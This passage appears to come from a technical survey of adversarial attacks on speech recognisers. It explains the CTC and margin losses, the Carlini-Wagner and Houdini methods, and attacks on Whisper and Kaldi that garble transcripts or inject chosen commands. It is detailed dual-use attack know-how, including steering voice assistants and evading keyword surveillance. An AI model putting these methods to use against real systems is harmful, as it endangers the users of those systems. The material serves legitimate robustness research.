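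They tried this on recordings of the 1,000 most common English words. Each of the five recognisers they tested, some of them commercial, eventually got at least 85% of the words wrong while the audio was still comprehensible. They counted audio as comprehensible if it was distorted no more than the average for speech compression in older mobile networks, a limit they consider conservative. Testing on single words favours the attacker, though, because the recogniser has no surrounding sentence to help it recover.

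Abdullah and colleagues attacked full sentences in another way, deleting half the components of a single speech sound about 31 milliseconds long and leaving the rest untouched. One recogniser then transcribed "masquerade parties tax one's imagination" as "stop". Vowels were the most sensitive sounds. They estimated from the similarity of the transcripts before and after the attack that one damaged sound would spoil about seven of the next ten words on the most vulnerable recogniser and about two on the least vulnerable.

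To check that people could still follow the speech, Abdullah and colleagues asked 61 listeners to transcribe a one-minute conversation played over the telephone. Accuracy was 98% on the untouched parts and 90% on the altered ones. They call the difference insignificant because the test gave a p-value of 2.4% and they had set a strict threshold of 1% beforehand. By the more common 5% threshold, it would be significant. The listeners understood most of the altered speech, but the study doesn't establish that the attack had no effect on their comprehension.

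Later researchers have had mixed results. When Olivier and Raj repeated the attack in 2022 on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings, it barely raised the WER at SNRs above 20 dB, where the deleted components, the faintest in the recording, held less than 1% of its energy. At lower SNRs, listeners could easily hear the damage.

Olivier and Raj point out that the two studies used different recordings and different measures of distortion. They also listened to the original team's published examples and found that the source audio was of lower quality than LibriSpeech's. They suggest that the attack works best on speech that is already difficult for a recogniser.

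*DistriBlock* (2023), a study of attack detection, supports the weaker result. It tested three attack strengths, and only the strongest, which deletes components holding up to about 10% of the signal's power, raised the WER enough to be a threat. But *Compensating Removed Frequency Components* (2023) reports a WER of 60% after attacks on single speech sounds and 79% after attacks on whole words.

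A recogniser's owner can also adapt it to the attack. *Attacks as Defenses* (2022) considered using the method for audio CAPTCHAs, the spoken puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Against an adapted recogniser, the puzzles needed far more distortion, and the study rejected the method for CAPTCHAs. Deleting weak frequencies can garble some speech on some recognisers, but it does not reliably do so inaudibly when the recording is clear.

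### Rebuilding the speech from altered features

A preprint from June 2026 combines gradients with a different way of changing the sound. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, add nothing to the waveform itself. They pass the recording through WavLM to get its features, a description of each frame that captures how the speech sounds, and perturb those. A vocoder, a neural network that turns such features into audio, then builds a new recording. With $E$ for the feature model and $V$ for the vocoder, the recogniser receives

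$$x_{\text{adv}} = V(E(x) + \delta)$$

The attacker adjusts $\delta$ to lower the probability that Whisper-small assigns to the true text. This takes 50 steps, or about ten seconds per recording. The attacker keeps $\delta$ to at most a tenth of the size of the features. Two penalties keep the result natural, one on features that jump from frame to frame and one on excess energy above 6,000 hertz. SNR is not very useful for judging such an attack, because a vocoder can shift every sample of the waveform without changing what a listener hears.

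The attack raised Whisper-small's word error rate (WER) on 999 LibriSpeech recordings from 4.75% to 75.43%. When Liao and colleagues removed the part of the objective that attacks the transcript and kept the rest, the WER was only 6.6%, so the vocoder alone adds few errors.

Ten volunteers transcribed the attacked audio with a WER of 5.47%, close to what Whisper-small achieves on clean recordings. They could not tell the altered version from the original in 86% of pairs, and when they heard only the altered audio, they found no marked distortion in 92% of samples. The gap between 5% and 75% is much too large to result from the choice of listeners, even with a panel of only ten.

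Some other attacks cause more errors than the feature attack. Under the same screening for sound quality, ordinary PGD reached an error rate of 61% on Whisper-small, but two refinements of gradient-sign attacks reached 78% and 79%. The feature attack's audio scored better on automatic quality ratings than the audio from any of these three.

### Where garbling falls short

A high WER does not always make a transcript useless. Suppose an attack turns "please lock the front door" into "pleas lok the frunt dor". Four of the five words are wrong, so the WER is 80%, yet anyone can read the sentence. In a real example from Abdullah and colleagues, "then the choreographer must arbitrate" became "Democrat ographer must arbitrate". This transcript is harder to read even though its WER is lower, at 60%, but a reader who knows the context might still guess the original.

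The attacker also can't choose which words to destroy. Abdullah and colleagues had in mind a caller who wants to escape a surveillance system that searches transcripts for keywords. If the attack ruins 45% of words at random and the caller says the keyword three times, the chance that at least one mention survives is

$$1 - 0.45^3 \approx 0.91$$

Even if the attack ruins 75% of words, the chance is still 58%. PGD raises the loss on the whole text, and its objective gives no extra weight to the word that matters.

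The attacker also does not control what replaces the lost words. Abdullah and colleagues say that their attack cannot produce chosen words, and the same is true of the other attacks here. The result may be a plausible but wrong sentence, a mixture of two languages or nothing. About a fifth of 266 sentences that Abdullah and colleagues altered with one setting produced no transcript. A blank or nonsensical transcript may prompt someone to listen to the recording, and it is no use to an attacker who wants a voice assistant to carry out a particular command.

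## How the CTC loss steers audio to a chosen transcript

To make a recogniser write "open every window right now", an attacker needs a number that falls smoothly as the output gets closer to that sentence, so that its gradient shows how to change each audio sample. Neither the transcript nor its WER meets this requirement.

### The transcript changes in jumps

Decoding outputs a single transcript. Suppose the target needs a "d" in some frame, but the recogniser gives "b" a probability of 0.60 there and "d" only 0.30. If a small change to the audio moves these to 0.55 and 0.35, the attacker has made progress, but greedy decoding still picks "b". The transcript and its WER against the target don't change until "d" overtakes "b". The WER therefore changes in steps as the audio changes gradually, so its gradient is zero between steps and undefined at each step.

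The word error rate (WER) is not smooth, a problem that Cisse and colleagues set out to solve in 2017. Developers get around it in training by using a smooth substitute, usually the CTC loss. Cisse and colleagues objected that nobody had proved a reliable link between the two, so an attacker who changes the CTC loss can only hope that the WER will change too.

Their own substitute, Houdini, keeps the WER in the formula and multiplies it by a smooth factor. Let $g(x, y)$ be the score that the recogniser gives to the text $y$ for the audio $x$, let $\hat y$ be the text it currently prefers, and let $\ell(\hat y, y)$ be the WER between them. Then

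$$\text{Houdini} = \Pr_{\gamma \sim N(0,1)}\big[\,g(x,y) - g(x,\hat y) < \gamma\,\big] \cdot \ell(\hat y, y)$$

The first factor is the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve exceeds the lead of $y$ over $\hat y$. It equals 0.5 when the two scores are level and approaches 1 as $\hat y$ pulls ahead, so the product never exceeds the WER and approaches it when the recogniser is confident. Within a single step, the WER is just a constant. The gradient comes from the two scores, which do vary smoothly. With $\Delta = g(x,y) - g(x,\hat y)$ it is

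$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-\Delta^2/2}\; \ell(\hat y, y)\, \big(\nabla_x g(x,\hat y) - \nabla_x g(x,y)\big)$$

An untargeted attacker follows this gradient uphill, which lowers the score of the true transcript and raises the scores of wrong ones. A targeted attacker replaces $y$ with the target transcript and follows the resulting gradient downhill.

### What Houdini achieved

Cisse and colleagues tested Houdini on a recogniser similar to DeepSpeech2, which had a WER of 12% on clean LibriSpeech recordings. For untargeted attacks on 2,620 recordings, Cisse and colleagues report these rates, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted size of the perturbation:

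| $\varepsilon$ | WER with the CTC loss | WER with Houdini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 46.5% |
| 0.1 | 29.8% | 66.5% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 85.4% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 96.1% |

In a listening test with about 100 people, apparently at the smallest of these sizes, listeners could distinguish 53.73% of the altered recordings from the originals, where guessing would give 50%. (The character error rates in the same results are hard to reconcile with the WER. At the largest size the character rate is 12%, or about two wrong characters for every three words, while nearly every word is wrong.)

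The untargeted attack used "forty two" as the competing text for every recording. Cisse and colleagues print only one of the resulting transcripts, "i great sinkt shink t frimsuss avir". In that case, raising the score of "forty two" damaged the true text but did not produce "forty two".

For targeted attacks they give two examples and no success rate. The last two rows below follow from their transcripts:

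| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | a great saint saint Francis Xavier | no thanks I am glad to give you such easy happiness |
| Target | a green thank saint frenzier | notty am right to leave you soggy happiness |
| Transcript under attack | a green thanked saint fredstus savia | no to ex i am right like aluse o yve have misser |
| WER against the speech | 67% | 82% |
| WER against the target | 60% | 125% |

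Both attacks would deny service, but neither produced its target, even though both targets share sounds with the original. Cisse and colleagues found that when the target sounded very different from the original, the attack made the transcript wrong but not similar to the target.

Cisse and colleagues don't establish why Houdini had limited success with targeted attacks on speech. The factor $e^{-\Delta^2/2}$ may have contributed. It is close to 1 when the two texts have similar scores, but falls to about 0.00000002 when the target's score is 6 lower, which makes the gradient almost vanish. An attacker can cancel that factor by using only the sign of the gradient, though, and the paper doesn't report how many steps were run on speech. Houdini could also already score whole texts, because its scores were computed with the algorithm behind the CTC loss. Carlini and Wagner may have succeeded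 a year later as much because they searched longer and more carefully as because they used a different loss.

### Adding up the alignments of a text

*Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves, Fernández and colleagues, 2006) introduced the CTC loss to train recognisers on recordings whose transcripts contain no timing. A training example might pair three seconds of audio with "please lock the front door" without marking where "lock" begins. A targeted attacker has a similar problem, because a target phrase like "open every window right now" has no natural timing in a recording of someone saying something else.

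Let $p_i(k)$ be the probability of symbol $k$ in frame $i$, and let $\pi$ be an alignment, one symbol per frame. The recogniser predicts the frames independently given the audio, so the probability of the alignment is a product:

$$\Pr(\pi \mid x) = \prod_i p_i(\pi_i)$$

Write $B(\pi)$ for the text that the decoder makes from an alignment by merging repeats and deleting blanks. The probability of a target $t$ is the sum over all alignments that reduce to it, and the CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that sum:

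$$\Pr(t \mid x) = \sum_{\pi:\, B(\pi) = t} \Pr(\pi \mid x), \qquad L_{\text{CTC}} = -\ln \Pr(t \mid x)$$

Take the model with three frames and the symbols "a", "b" and blank, and suppose that each symbol has probability 1/3 in every frame. Each of the 27 alignments then has probability 1/27. Five of them give "ab":

- a b _
- a _ b
- _ a b
- a a b
- a b b

The probability of "ab" is therefore 5/27, or 0.185, and its loss is $-\ln 0.185 = 1.69$. The text "bab" has only one alignment, so its loss is $\ln 27 = 3.30$. If the audio changed so that the model gave probability 1 to "a", then "b", then blank, the probability of "ab" would rise to 1 and its loss would fall to 0. The loss falls gradually along the way, even while the transcript stays the same.

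For real recordings nobody could list the alignments. Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, gives their number for a text of $U$ symbols without doubled letters in $T$ frames:

$$\binom{T+U}{T-U}$$

For "ab" in three frames, this is $\binom{5}{1} = 5$, as listed. "Open every window right now" has 27 symbols, counting spaces, and about $10^{46}$ alignments in the 150 frames of a three-second recording.

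### The forward recursion

Graves and colleagues avoid listing every alignment by merging partial alignments frame by frame. If two partial alignments have reached the same point in the text by the same frame, they can continue in the same ways, so the algorithm keeps only the sum of their probabilities.

First, one puts a blank before, between and after the letters. The text "ab" becomes the five-position sequence $z$ = "_ a _ b _". Let $\alpha_i(s)$ be the total probability of all partial alignments that stand at position $s$ after $i$ frames. An alignment can begin at the first blank or at the first letter. In each later frame it can stay where it is, advance by one position, or jump over a blank from one letter to the next:

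$$\alpha_i(s) = p_i(z_s)\,\big[\alpha_{i-1}(s) + \alpha_{i-1}(s-1) + \alpha_{i-1}(s-2)\big]$$

The last term, the jump, applies only if $z_s$ is a letter and differs from the letter two positions earlier. For "bb", the jump would put two b's in neighbouring frames, and the decoder would merge them into one.

In the uniform example, every partial alignment of a given length has the same probability, so it is enough to count them:

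| Position | After frame 1 | After frame 2 | After frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: blank | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2: "a" | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3: blank | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4: "b" | 0 | 1 | **4** |
| 5: blank | 0 | 0 | **1** |

The 4 in the last column is the sum of three entries in the column before it: 1 for staying at "b", 1 for advancing from the middle blank, and 2 for jumping from "a". A complete alignment must end at the last letter or the final blank, so there are 4 + 1 = 5 alignments, each with probability 1/27, as in the list.

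For the 27-symbol sentence, the sequence with blanks has 55 positions, so the table has 150 × 55 = 8,250 entries in place of $10^{46}$ alignments. Each entry is a few additions and one multiplication, and all of these have derivatives. (Software usually works with logarithms, because a product of 150 small probabilities can become too small for the computer to represent.)

### How the gradient chooses the timing

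Before the recogniser produces probabilities, it gives each symbol in each frame an unrestricted score, $u_i(k)$. A function called softmax then turns the scores of a frame into probabilities that add up to 1. Graves and colleagues derived how the loss depends on these scores. In simpler notation,

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CTC}}}{\partial u_i(k)} = p_i(k) - q_i(k)$$

Here $q_i(k)$ is the share of the target's total probability that comes from alignments with symbol $k$ in frame $i$. A second recursion, which runs backwards from the last frame, supplies the other half of what one needs to compute it. (Two intermediate equations in their printed derivation contain slips: one adds up all frames where it should use a single frame, and the other has a stray minus sign.)

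Lowering the loss therefore raises a symbol's score wherever its share $q$ is greater than its present probability $p$. In the uniform example, four of the five alignments of "ab" have "a" in the first frame, so $q_1(a)$ is 0.8 while $p_1(a)$ is 0.33. The differences $q - p$ are:

| Frame | "a" | "b" | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.47 | −0.33 | −0.13 |
| 2 | +0.07 | +0.07 | −0.13 |
| 3 | −0.33 | +0.47 | −0.13 |

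Following the gradient makes "a" more likely at the start and "b" more likely at the end. In the middle frame, it raises the probability of both letters equally, because either one can produce the target transcript.

Suppose the sound in the middle frame already resembles a "b", with probabilities of 0.2 for "a", 0.6 for "b" and 0.2 for the blank. The push for "b" in the last frame drops from 0.47 to 0.33, because the "b" may already have occurred in the middle frame. The push for "a" in the first frame rises from 0.47 to 0.56, because a "b" in the middle frame requires an "a" in the first. In the middle frame, the push for "b" is now three times as strong as the push for "a".

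So the attacker only has to supply the text. The gradient places each letter where the recording already somewhat supports it and shifts the other letters to fit. An alignment that gains probability in one step contributes more to $q$ in the next, which reinforces these placements. According to Hannun, CTC models end up with most of the probability on a single alignment in some problems, but this isn't guaranteed.

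An attacker who fixed the timing beforehand could use a simpler loss that handles each frame separately. But without knowing how the recogniser would respond, the attacker would be choosing one of $10^{46}$ possible alignments, and a poor choice might need a much louder perturbation. This problem disappears only when the target has as many symbols as the recording has frames, because then there is just one alignment.

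The chain rule carries the loss's gradient from the scores back through the network to the audio. Training uses the same computation, but as The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* explains, it adjusts the model and keeps the recordings fixed, while an attack does the reverse. The attacker can't change every frame's scores exactly as the gradient indicates, because changing one frame usually also changes its neighbours.

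### When a low loss is enough

If the CTC loss on the target transcript is below $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), the target has a probability of more than one half. No other transcript can be as probable, so a decoder that finds the most probable transcript must return the target.

In an untargeted attack, a high loss on the true text does not guarantee that the transcript is mostly wrong, since a single very unlikely word can be enough to cause it. Targeted attacks are harder, but their loss is more closely tied to their goal.

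Real decoders weaken the guarantee a little. In the earlier two-frame example, the text "a" has a probability of 0.64 and so a loss of 0.45, yet greedy decoding returns an empty transcript. A language model can also change which text the decoder returns. Hannun gives the usual rule, which multiplies a text's CTC probability by a power of its probability under the language model. A target with a CTC probability of 0.5 could then lose to a text with 0.1 if the language model assigned that text a much higher probability.

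An attacker can also succeed long before the loss is that low. In Carlini and Wagner's 2018 test, the transcript was already correct at a loss just below 10, and a loss of 10 corresponds to a probability of $e^{-10}$, about 1 in 22,000. The system can output the target at such a low probability because the remaining probability is spread over an enormous number of other texts.

For example, suppose one alignment accounts for nearly all of the target's probability, and its symbols have probability 0.7 in 28 frames and almost 1 in the rest. The target's probability is then about $0.7^{28}$, or 0.00005, and the loss is 10. Greedy decoding still picks the right symbol in every frame, because no other symbol in those 28 frames can have a probability above 0.3.

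### Carlini and Wagner's first stage

Carlini and Wagner began with the problem they actually wanted to solve, which is to find the quietest perturbation that yields the target:

$$\text{minimise } \text{dB}_x(\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t$$

Here $\text{dB}_x(\delta)$ is the relative peak level, and the altered samples must also stay within the range of a 16-bit recording. Gradient descent works badly on this formulation because the condition on the transcript $C$ changes in jumps. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the condition with the CTC loss on the target, which they added to the quantity to minimise.

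The peak level caused a second difficulty. Only the loudest sample determines it, so a gradient step lowers that sample and may leave another one as the loudest. Such a search tends to oscillate around a solution without settling. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised the sum of the squared samples, which gives every sample a reason to shrink, and turned the peak level into a limit, $\tau$:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot L_{\text{CTC}}(x+\delta, t) \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

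The constant $c$ sets the balance. A large $c$ favours the right transcript over a quiet perturbation, and a small one does the opposite.

The search has four parts:

1. Set $\tau$ high enough that even a loud perturbation is allowed.
2. Compute the gradient of the combined objective with respect to every audio sample, through the network and the frequency analysis, and update the perturbation.
3. When the recogniser writes the target exactly, lower $\tau$ and continue from the current perturbation.
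4. Stop when no further solution turns up, and keep the quietest one found.

The updates use Adam, a common optimisation method that adjusts the step for each audio sample based on the size of its recent gradients. Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 5,000 steps and set the learning rate, which controls step size, to 10, for samples with values up to about 32,000.

Untargeted PGD keeps the perturbation within a fixed size limit, while Carlini and Wagner's search tries to shrink the perturbation while still producing the chosen transcript. Their approach suits a targeted attack because the attacker gains nothing from further disrupting the transcription once it matches the target exactly.

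Carlini and Wagner also changed the whole recording at every step, whereas earlier work on hidden voice commands, sounds that a recogniser can transcribe but a person cannot understand, built the audio one frame at a time. They computed the gradient for all frames together, so they could account for how a change near the start affected later letters. To do this, they had to differentiate through the frequency analysis, which earlier researchers had found difficult.

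For the evaluation, they took the first 100 test recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice, a public collection of read sentences, and chose ten wrong transcripts at random for each. They excluded targets that were impossible for a given recording. A CTC recogniser outputs at most one symbol per frame, so a 50-frame recording cannot yield 60 letters, whatever the perturbation.

All 1,000 attacks produced the target exactly. On average, the perturbation peaked 31 dB below the speech, which Carlini and Wagner compare to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. At that level, if the speech peaks at 10,000, the perturbation peaks at about 280.

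Since $\tau$ starts high and falls only after a success, a difficult target leads to a louder perturbation rather than a failure, so the 100% success rate is not measured at a fixed loudness. The difficulty appears instead in how widely the loudness varied, with 95% of the levels between −45 and −15 dB. For speech with a peak of 10,000, those limits correspond to perturbation peaks of about 56 and 1,780, and the second is nearly a fifth of the speech's peak.

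A popular account published in The Gradient in 2018 claims that any listener would notice the alteration after this first stage, but Carlini and Wagner report no listening test to support this. The claim is plausible at −15 dB but doubtful at −45 dB.

Each successful attack shows that a perturbation of its size is enough, so it gives an upper bound on the size $D(t)$ defined earlier. A better search might find a quieter perturbation, and Carlini and Wagner found many quieter ones by changing the loss.

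### Why the CTC loss wastes effort

Lowering the CTC loss makes letters more probable even when they are already right. In Carlini and Wagner's example, the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser currently writes "ABCX". Only the last letter has to change, but lowering the loss also makes the "A" more probable.

The logarithm makes this quite costly. Take a fixed alignment, for which the loss is the sum of $-\ln p$ over the frames, and compare two frames:

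| Frame | Target symbol | Strongest rival | Possible change | Fall in the loss | Effect on the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already right | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.41 | none |
| Still wrong | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.41 | corrects the symbol |

(In the second frame, the rival's probability drops to about 0.39 if it and the other symbols' probabilities fall in proportion.) Both changes multiply a probability by 1.5, so both lower the loss by $\ln 1.5$. They are equally useful to an optimiser that uses only the loss, so it will start with the first if that takes a slightly smaller perturbation.

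The gradient formula leads to the same conclusion. Nearly all of the target's probability is on this alignment, so $q$ is close to 1 for its symbols. The push is 0.4 in the frame that is already right and 0.7 in the one that is wrong. It shrinks as the symbol becomes more certain but never reaches zero. In a long sentence, dozens of frames that are already right can together take up more of the perturbation than the one frame that still determines the result.

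Some of that extra certainty can be useful, for example if the recording later picks up noise, but it doesn't help an attacker who wants the quietest perturbation on a file that no noise will be added to.

### The second stage

Carlini and Wagner's remedy is a margin loss that stops rewarding a symbol once it leads its frame. For frame $i$ and required symbol $k$ it should be

$$m_i(k) = \max\Big(\max_{j \ne k} p_i(j) - p_i(k),\; 0\Big)$$

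This is how far the highest-scoring other symbol is ahead of the target symbol, or zero if none is ahead. In the frames above, the loss is 0 for the first frame, where the target symbol already leads (0.30 − 0.60 is negative), and 0.20 for the second, where it doesn't. Reducing the loss therefore means correcting only the second frame.

Carlini and Wagner's paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, $p_i(k) - \max_{j \ne k} p_i(j)$. That version would give 0.30 for the first frame and 0 for the second, so minimising it would weaken symbols that lead and ignore those that trail. The surrounding text describes the correct behaviour, so the printed order is a misprint. Their formula for making speech transcribe as silence has the same reversal. The formula here uses probabilities, as theirs does, although they later call the loss "logit-based", which would mean it compares the scores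 before softmax. The same symbol leads a frame under either measure, but the gradients differ.

A frame-by-frame margin requires a fixed alignment, which specifies the symbol each frame should give. Trying every alignment is impossible, so Carlini and Wagner got one from the first stage, the CTC attack. They took a successful recording from that attack, read off the most likely symbol in each frame, and held that sequence $\pi$ fixed. The second stage then started from the perturbation found in the first.

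They also gave each frame its own weight. Some characters are harder to produce than others, and a single constant $c$ has to be large enough for the hardest one. Everywhere else it then puts too much emphasis on the transcript and too little on quietness. With a separate weight $c_i$ for each frame, the objective becomes

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + \sum_i c_i\, m_i(\pi_i) \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

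Once the chosen symbol scores highest in a frame, its margin loss there is zero, and only the perturbation's squared size is left to reduce. The optimiser shrinks the perturbation until the symbol is about to lose its lead, where further shrinking would make the margin loss rise. However, the second stage allows only the alignment found by the first. If the first stage ended with "a _ b", the second no longer allows "a b b", even though both give "ab" and the latter might by then need a smaller perturbation.

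On the same 100 recordings, the perturbation's mean peak level relative to the speech fell from −31 to −38 dB. That 7 dB drop reduces the perturbation's peak by a factor of 2.2, from about 280 to about 126 for speech that peaks at 10,000. In earlier work on images, Carlini and Wagner had found that the choice of loss could change a perturbation's size by a factor of three or more, and they describe the effect on audio as smaller.

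The margin loss may not account for all of the 7 dB. The second stage also used separate weights and started from a perturbation that already worked, and Carlini and Wagner don't report how much each contributed. They also designed the second stage for greedy decoding only, which is an easier test.

With beam search decoding, the new transcripts were often closer to the target than to the original speech but did not match the target exactly. The two-frame example shows how this can happen. If the target is an empty transcript, the blank leads 0.6 to 0.4 in both frames, so the margin loss is zero and greedy decoding returns the empty transcript. But the alignments of "a" have a total probability of 0.64, against 0.36 for the empty transcript, so a beam search returns "a". The CTC loss on the empty transcript would still be 1.02, and minimizing it would keep raising the blank probabilities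 even though greedy decoding already returns the target.

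## Targeted attacks on recognisers without CTC

The smooth score that a targeted attack needs can come from losses other than CTC. Training a neural recogniser by gradient descent also requires such a score, so the recogniser normally comes with a loss that an attacker can reuse. *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (2021) applies the same attack objective to three designs and changes only the loss: CTC for a CTC model, cross-entropy for an encoder-decoder model and the transducer loss for a transducer.

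### Scoring a text token by token

An encoder-decoder model's probability for the whole target $t$ is the product of its token probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of that product:

$$\Pr(t \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \Pr(t_j \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}), \qquad L = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ln \Pr(t_j \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

This loss does not sum over alignments. An attention mechanism weighs the parts of the recording anew for each token, so neither the loss nor the attack requires specifying which frame belongs to which word.

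If the loss is below $\ln 2$, every factor in the product exceeds one half, so greedy decoding is certain to produce the target. A CTC loss below $\ln 2$ does not guarantee this.

At higher losses the score can be misleading, because it is computed as if the decoder had already output the target's earlier tokens. (Training does the same, which is called teacher forcing.) For example, the loss on "every" measures how likely "every" is after "open". But the model might currently begin its transcript with "please", and "lock" may be far more likely than "every" after that.

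Suppose a target has ten tokens, the first with probability 0.1 and the other nine with probability 0.99 each. The average loss is 0.24, the same as if every token had a probability of about 0.79. But if another token has a probability above 0.1 in the first position, greedy decoding picks that one. The nine values of 0.99 then no longer apply, because they were conditional on the correct first token, and the transcript may contain none of the target. If the last token were the unlikely one instead, the average loss would be the same, but the first nine tokens would be right. Beam search can sometimes recover from a bad start because it keeps several openings and compares the complete texts later.

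### The first token in Whisper

In 2022, Olivier and Raj found that the standard Carlini-Wagner attack had trouble fooling Whisper, and that the first token was particularly hard to push towards the target. They don't explain why. One plausible reason is that earlier target tokens make later ones more likely. After "open every", the decoder's language modelling makes "window" a reasonable continuation, but the first word has no earlier words to make it likely, and the audio comes from a different sentence.

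They gave the first token more weight. With $\ell_j$ for the loss on token $j$, the new loss is

$$L_\lambda = \frac{1}{n+\lambda}\Big[(1+\lambda)\,\ell_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{n} \ell_j\Big]$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the ordinary average. Olivier and Raj used $\lambda = 1$, which counts the first token twice and, in a ten-token target, raises its share of the total weight from 1/10 to 2/11.

That is enough to change what the optimiser does. Suppose one change to the audio lowers the first token's loss by 0.30, and another change of the same size lowers the loss of each of the other nine tokens by 0.04, or 0.36 in total. The second change lowers the ordinary average more. If the first token has double weight, the first change counts as 0.60 and lowers the weighted average more.

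The paper's targeted results on Whisper all use this loss, and the attack succeeds on between about half and all of the recordings, depending on the model. The paper reports no success rate for the unweighted version, so its results don't show how much the extra weight contributed.

Targeted attacks on other encoder-decoder models have succeeded with a plain cross-entropy loss. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) attacked the Lingvo recogniser on 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings. Each target was another LibriSpeech sentence of about the same length. They adjusted the perturbation in small gradient-sign steps, checked every ten steps whether the recogniser output the target, and cut the perturbation's maximum permitted size by at least a fifth whenever it did. After 1,000 steps, they used another 4,000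 to move the perturbation towards frequencies where the speech would mask it.

Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 altered recordings exactly as the attacker intended, but got only 58.6% of the sentences completely right on the unaltered recordings.

### Choosing the timing in advance

Older hybrid recognisers represent words as sequences of states, each a short piece of a speech sound. A neural network estimates how likely each state is in each frame, and a separate decoder then searches for the best word sequence using a pronunciation dictionary and a grammar. These recognisers have no loss over whole texts that an attacker could reuse directly, so the attacker has to convert the target sentence into one state per frame before using a frame-by-frame loss.

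Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, did this for Kaldi, an open-source toolkit:

1. Kaldi's forced-alignment algorithm takes the original recording and the target text and finds the timing at which they fit best. If it finds none, the attacker divides the recording equally among the target's states.
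2. The attacker computes the cross-entropy between the network's present outputs and the desired states.
3. The gradient goes back through the network and the frequency analysis to the audio samples. Schönherr and colleagues built the analysis into the network as extra layers to make this possible.
4. The attacker scales the gradient down at frequencies where a listener would notice a change, and then updates the audio.
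5. After repeating steps 2 to 4, typically 500 times, the attacker runs the full decoder to see whether the target comes out.

In one of their examples, a sentence about the cost of a Disney project became "I am a space invader coming for you".

Unlike the CTC loss, forced alignment commits the attack to one timing at the start. Schönherr and colleagues compared it with the cruder equal division, and so measured what a poor choice costs. They used 70 recordings of read newspaper text. The last column gives their measure of audible noise, the average amount by which the perturbation exceeds the threshold of hearing:

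| Timing | Limit on audible changes | WER against the target | Audible noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | none | 1.43% | 11.62 dB |
| Equal division | yes | 64.29% | 7.04 dB |
| Forced alignment | yes | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |

Better timing matters mainly when the attacker wants the perturbation to be hard to hear. Without a limit on audible changes, even the crude timing gave almost perfect transcripts. With the limit, the better timing removed more than two fifths of the word errors and also made the perturbation quieter.

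A WER of 36% still leaves about one target word in three wrong. Schönherr and colleagues also report perfect transcripts in up to 98% of cases, but to get them they relaxed the hearing limit by another 20 dB and allowed up to 5,000 steps. They also left out targets with more than six speech sounds per second of audio, because errors increased above about four per second.

### Transducers

A transducer adds up alignments as CTC does, but the probability of each symbol also depends on the symbols already written. *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) arranges the possibilities in a grid, with the audio frames along one side and the target's symbols along the other. At each point the model can write the next symbol, which moves one step along the text, or output a blank, which moves on to the next frame. Each path through the grid is one alignment. "ab" in three frames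 has six paths, compared with five alignments under CTC. Let $\alpha(i,u)$ be the total probability of reaching frame $i$ with $u$ symbols written, $b$ the probability of a blank and $s$ that of the next target symbol. Then

$$\alpha(i,u) = \alpha(i-1,u)\, b(i-1,u) + \alpha(i,u-1)\, s(i,u-1)$$

Multiplying the sum at the far corner by the probability of a final blank gives the probability of the target. The negative logarithm of this probability is differentiable, so a targeted attacker can use it in the same way as the CTC loss.

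### One attack on seven recognisers

In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, also from 2022, Olivier and Raj ran the Carlini-Wagner attack against several recogniser designs. They used 100 LibriSpeech recordings and 5,000 steps, and chose each recording's target from three sentences, taking the one closest in length to the true text. Some of the recognisers were LSTMs, recurrent networks that carry a memory from frame to frame. The others were Transformers, which relate all frames to one another directly, or wav2vec 2.0 models, which also contain a Transformer.

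| Recogniser | Exact match with the target | WER against the target | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 66% | 17.0% | 14 dB |
| LSTM with CTC | 91% | 4.6% | 23 dB |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 100% | 0% | 37 dB |
| Transformer with CTC | 100% | 0% | 40 dB |
| Three wav2vec 2.0 models | 100% | 0% | 32 to 35 dB |

The LSTM and Transformer rows show the effect of the decoder, because each CTC model is the corresponding encoder-decoder model with the decoder removed. With the decoder, the attack on the Transformer needed a perturbation 3 dB louder, or about 1.4 times as large in amplitude. The attack on the LSTM needed one 9 dB louder, or 2.8 times as large, and succeeded less often. The type of network made a bigger difference. The LSTM needed a perturbation seven times as large as the Transformer did when both used CTC, and fourteen times as large when both had a decoder.

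Untargeted PGD reversed the ranking of the two network types. At the same SNR, the Transformers made fewer errors than the LSTMs, so they looked more robust under PGD but less robust under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

The two attacks have different goals, update the perturbation differently and run for different numbers of steps (100 for PGD), so the experiment can't isolate the cause of the reversal, and Olivier and Raj don't explain it.

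A perturbation that makes a recogniser output an unrelated sentence also confuses it, so Transformers cannot be easy to steer to such a sentence but hard to confuse. In the Whisper study, Olivier and Raj also attacked a Transformer trained on LibriSpeech. The targeted attack produced the exact target sentence on all 17 recordings at an average SNR of 37 dB. Untargeted PGD, tested on 75 recordings with a slightly louder perturbation at 35 dB, reached a WER of 75.9%. More damaging perturbations of about that size evidently existed, but PGD did not find them.

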